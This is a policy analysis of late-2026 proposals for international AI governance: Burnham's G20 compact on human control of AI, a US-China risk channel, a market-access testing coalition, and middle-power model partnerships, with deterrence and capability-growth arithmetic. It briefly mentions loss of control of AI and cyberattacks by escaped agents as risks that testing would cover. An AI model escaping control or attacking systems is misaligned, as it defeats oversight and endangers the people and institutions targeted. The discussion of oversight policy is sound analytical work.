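Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he wanted the G20 to agree on a compact when its leaders meet in his home city, Manchester, in November 2027. The Greek news site enikos.gr, which summarizes an analysis by Politico, lists his four principles:

- people should remain in control of AI
- AI laboratories should be open about their new discoveries
- someone independent should verify how developers manage risks
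- the world should get as much benefit from the technology as possible

The compact would also call for incident reporting, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

Nobody opposes the first principle, that people should stay in control of AI, and Trump and Xi have both endorsed some version of it. Turning it into a test is harder. In a letter to Burnham, quoted in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), UK AISI warns that nobody yet knows how to make sure a model always behaves the way its developers want. A government could therefore promise to keep people in control and have no reliable way to show that it had.

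British officials therefore plan to begin with technical standards. The Prime Minister's Office has promised that UK AISI will publish details before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. According to the people Politico interviewed, many of these first standards are already under discussion or in development, and AI companies could largely police them themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would come later and would probably meet resistance from the United States, China or both. Starting with standards makes it easier for everyone to join, but it postpones independent verification, which would reduce the world's reliance on companies' promises.

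Politico's sources had many doubts. Burnham and his team worked on the four principles over the weekend before he presented them. Tim Clement-Jones, who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said they needed much more work. A member of Burnham's party thought Beijing and Washington had no idea what Britain wanted from the G20. The Miami summit has no separate session on technology, and the war in Ukraine will probably dominate it. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate at the G20 for British prime ministers, expects Burnham only to give a speech there, and detailed talks to follow in 2027.

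One source also told Politico that Burnham had asked UK AISI to write down its most serious concerns in time for his committee appearance. If so, a government's political needs determined when its testing institute issued a warning, though Burnham did not necessarily choose what the warning said.

The 2009 London summit is a good precedent for using the G20. Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the group, used the summit to strengthen financial regulation after the banking crisis. The leaders set up the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators but can't give them orders. However, the crisis had already struck most large economies, including America's, and the US government wanted action. The AI incidents of 2026 have been frightening but much less expensive, and G20 members decide by consensus, so Trump could block a compact on his own.

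The UN's schedule is no faster, with a plenary meeting due on 15 December and the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN conference that met in Geneva in July, due in May 2027. Every member state can take part in the Dialogue, including those outside the G20, but it can't bind them.

Burnham himself has said that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards. In February, UK AISI estimated that the cyber abilities of AI models were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, they would reach about 1.6 times today's level by mid-March, when G20 negotiators usually settle the outline of a summit agreement, 2.2 times by mid-May, and more than five times by the time the leaders reached Manchester. Standards based on the most capable models of December 2026 would need several revisions before the leaders signed them.

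### Starting with the two leading powers

An agreement between the United States and China would need only two signatures and cover about 90% of the world's AI computing power. Both countries would gain from fewer accidents and fewer false alarms about each other's intentions, and they could keep their lead over everyone else. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade expert quoted in Global Times, thinks the US government wants the two countries to manage risks jointly while the United States keeps its technological advantage. China would have less reason to accept that bargain if it meant staying behind permanently.

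How much the leading AI powers could agree on depends on how well each could catch the others cheating. In an invented example, two governments each value a year of mutual restraint at 10. A government that secretly breaks the agreement gains 30 if undetected and loses 20 if caught. If *p* is the probability of detection, cheating is worth 30(1 − *p*) − 20*p* on average, or 30 − 50*p*. That is less than 10 when *p* is above 0.4, so a system that detected more than 40% of violations would be enough to deter both governments.

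Suppose the governments believe, as Trump said, that whoever wins in AI wins everything, and they value successful cheating at 100. Cheating is then worth 100 − 120*p*, and *p* must be above 0.75. Inspectors can't yet rule out hidden facilities of up to 100,000 chips, so a deal to limit training would be hard to trust at that level. So politicians' beliefs about the prize matter as much as inspectors' equipment. A warning channel needs far less trust, since a government that sends a false alarm or hides a real one gains much less than one that secretly trains the best model.

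Either government could stop the dialogue at any time, and because it is part of their trade negotiations, it could suffer when those go badly. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened to retaliate. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the two countries' trade truce expires in January. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that September's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

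A two-power arrangement would probably test for loss of control, including cyberattacks by escaped agents, because an accident in one country could look like an attack to the other. It would also consider the danger to nuclear command systems for the same reason. It would almost certainly ignore discrimination and effects on work, and the two governments would never agree on a test of political content. Other countries would benefit from better containment at OpenAI or DeepSeek, but they would have no right to hear about a failure.

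The US-China channel is still the fastest way to get something small done. Trump and Xi agreed on it in a single visit, and officials could exchange testing methods within weeks. Anything requiring inspectors would take much longer, because the two sides would first have to agree on equipment they both trusted.

### Using access to markets

The countries that signed the September statement could, without waiting for the United States and China, refuse to let a model onto their markets until qualified evaluators had tested it to a common standard. The EU already has much of the legal power to do this, including the power to order a model's withdrawal. If Canada, Australia, Singapore and others joined in, developers would face one set of tests instead of many, and a member such as Kenya would receive results it could not have obtained alone.

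However, developers could weaken the scheme by releasing a model immediately in other countries and delaying it only in the coalition's. Suppose a company expects to earn $100 million from a model in its first year, spread evenly over the 12 months, with $30 million coming from the coalition's countries. The coalition demands a test that takes a month, and the company never recovers sales missed during a delay. Leaving the coalition's markets would cost the company $30 million, and delaying the release everywhere would cost about $8 million. Delaying it only in the coalition's countries would cost $2.5 million.

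The coalition would get its test and probably improve the model for everyone, because a company that fixed a flaw for European customers would have little reason to leave it in for American ones. But for a month, attackers elsewhere could use the untested version against the coalition's hospitals. The rule would also not cover accidents in developers' own laboratories unless the coalition could demand evidence about models not yet on sale.

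Market access gives the coalition even less power over companies that give their models away. A Chinese developer that publishes a model for anyone to download may have few sales in Europe to lose. A court can order a website to remove the file, but people who already have copies will keep them.

The US government could block the scheme indirectly. It could threaten tariffs against countries that delayed American products, and it has already told its own testing centre to protect American technology from burdensome foreign regulation. It could also restrict supply: the June export directive led Anthropic to disable two models for every customer for 18 days. If a coalition's businesses rely on American AI, its threat to refuse a product might be weaker than an American threat to withhold it. Members would be tempted to leave the coalition in return for a separate deal.

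This coalition would probably test for more risks than the two leading powers would. The EU's Code of Practice already covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, and a coalition that included Kenya and Singapore could add tests for fraud and tests in more languages at little cost. The coalition would be weaker at testing for biological weapons risks, because the governments that hold the relevant secrets would keep the best test material. Canada and Australia share intelligence with the United States, but they could not pass American secrets to the other members without permission.

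How fast the coalition could act depends on whether it used existing law. The AI Office could ask developers for more evidence now. New legislation could take much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and began enforcing its rules for the most capable models in August 2026. Countries that agree on a plan in principle can also take a long time to decide who will pay for it. Politico's sources compared Burnham's plan with the "coalition of the willing" for Ukraine, whose members have spent almost two years on security arrangements that still don't exist.

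### Middle powers with models of their own

Some of these countries could instead pool their money and chips to build frontier models together. Belfield's alliance would do this under American leadership, but a partnership of, say, Canada, Germany, Japan and Britain could try it without the United States. An order from Washington could then no longer cut the members off from their best models. Their institutes could examine the models' inner workings as often as they liked, and engineers who had trained a frontier model would be better at testing someone else's.

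Computing power is the obvious difficulty. Countries other than the United States and China have only about a tenth of the world's total between them. Belfield expected a single training run to need five gigawatts by 2030, enough to power about five million H100-equivalent chips at Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of power to chips. Later chips will need less electricity for the same work, but the partnership would still have to spend enormous sums before it had anything to test.

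The United States could also withhold the chips. So far it has aimed its strictest controls at China, and Bessent says the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, is still the most advanced that China can buy under license. But Trump said in November that he would not let American companies build data centers overseas. The partnership would have some bargaining power, because ASML is Dutch and two of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. Using that power would mean threatening an ally that most of the members depend on for their defense.

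Being slightly behind would matter too. According to UK AISI, the best downloadable models are four to seven months behind closed ones at cyber tasks. If capability doubles every 4.7 months, the leading closed models would be 1.8 to 2.8 times as capable. A partnership that matched this gap would have done well, but it still could not learn from its own models what the newest American ones could do.

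The members would probably test their own models for the usual security risks and for problems in their own languages. Like the members of Belfield's alliance, they would be judging their own investment. A country outside the partnership would be no more likely than it is today to have its concerns included in the tests.

A third serious competitor would also make it harder to keep an agreement to slow down. If each party independently has a 90% chance of honoring a deal, the chance that all of them honor it is 81% with two parties and 73% with three. The partnership might hope that a successful model would earn it a seat at the negotiations, much as Britain and France became recognized nuclear powers by building bombs. Winning a seat this way would help its members but encourage other countries to do the same.

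This is the slowest of the three routes, since the members would need years to build data centers and recruit staff before they could train a model near the frontier. For a tiny fraction of the cost, they could fund a joint team of testers and a secure place for it to work. They would still have to ask American companies for access to their models, but they could ask together and offer the companies one test instead of several.
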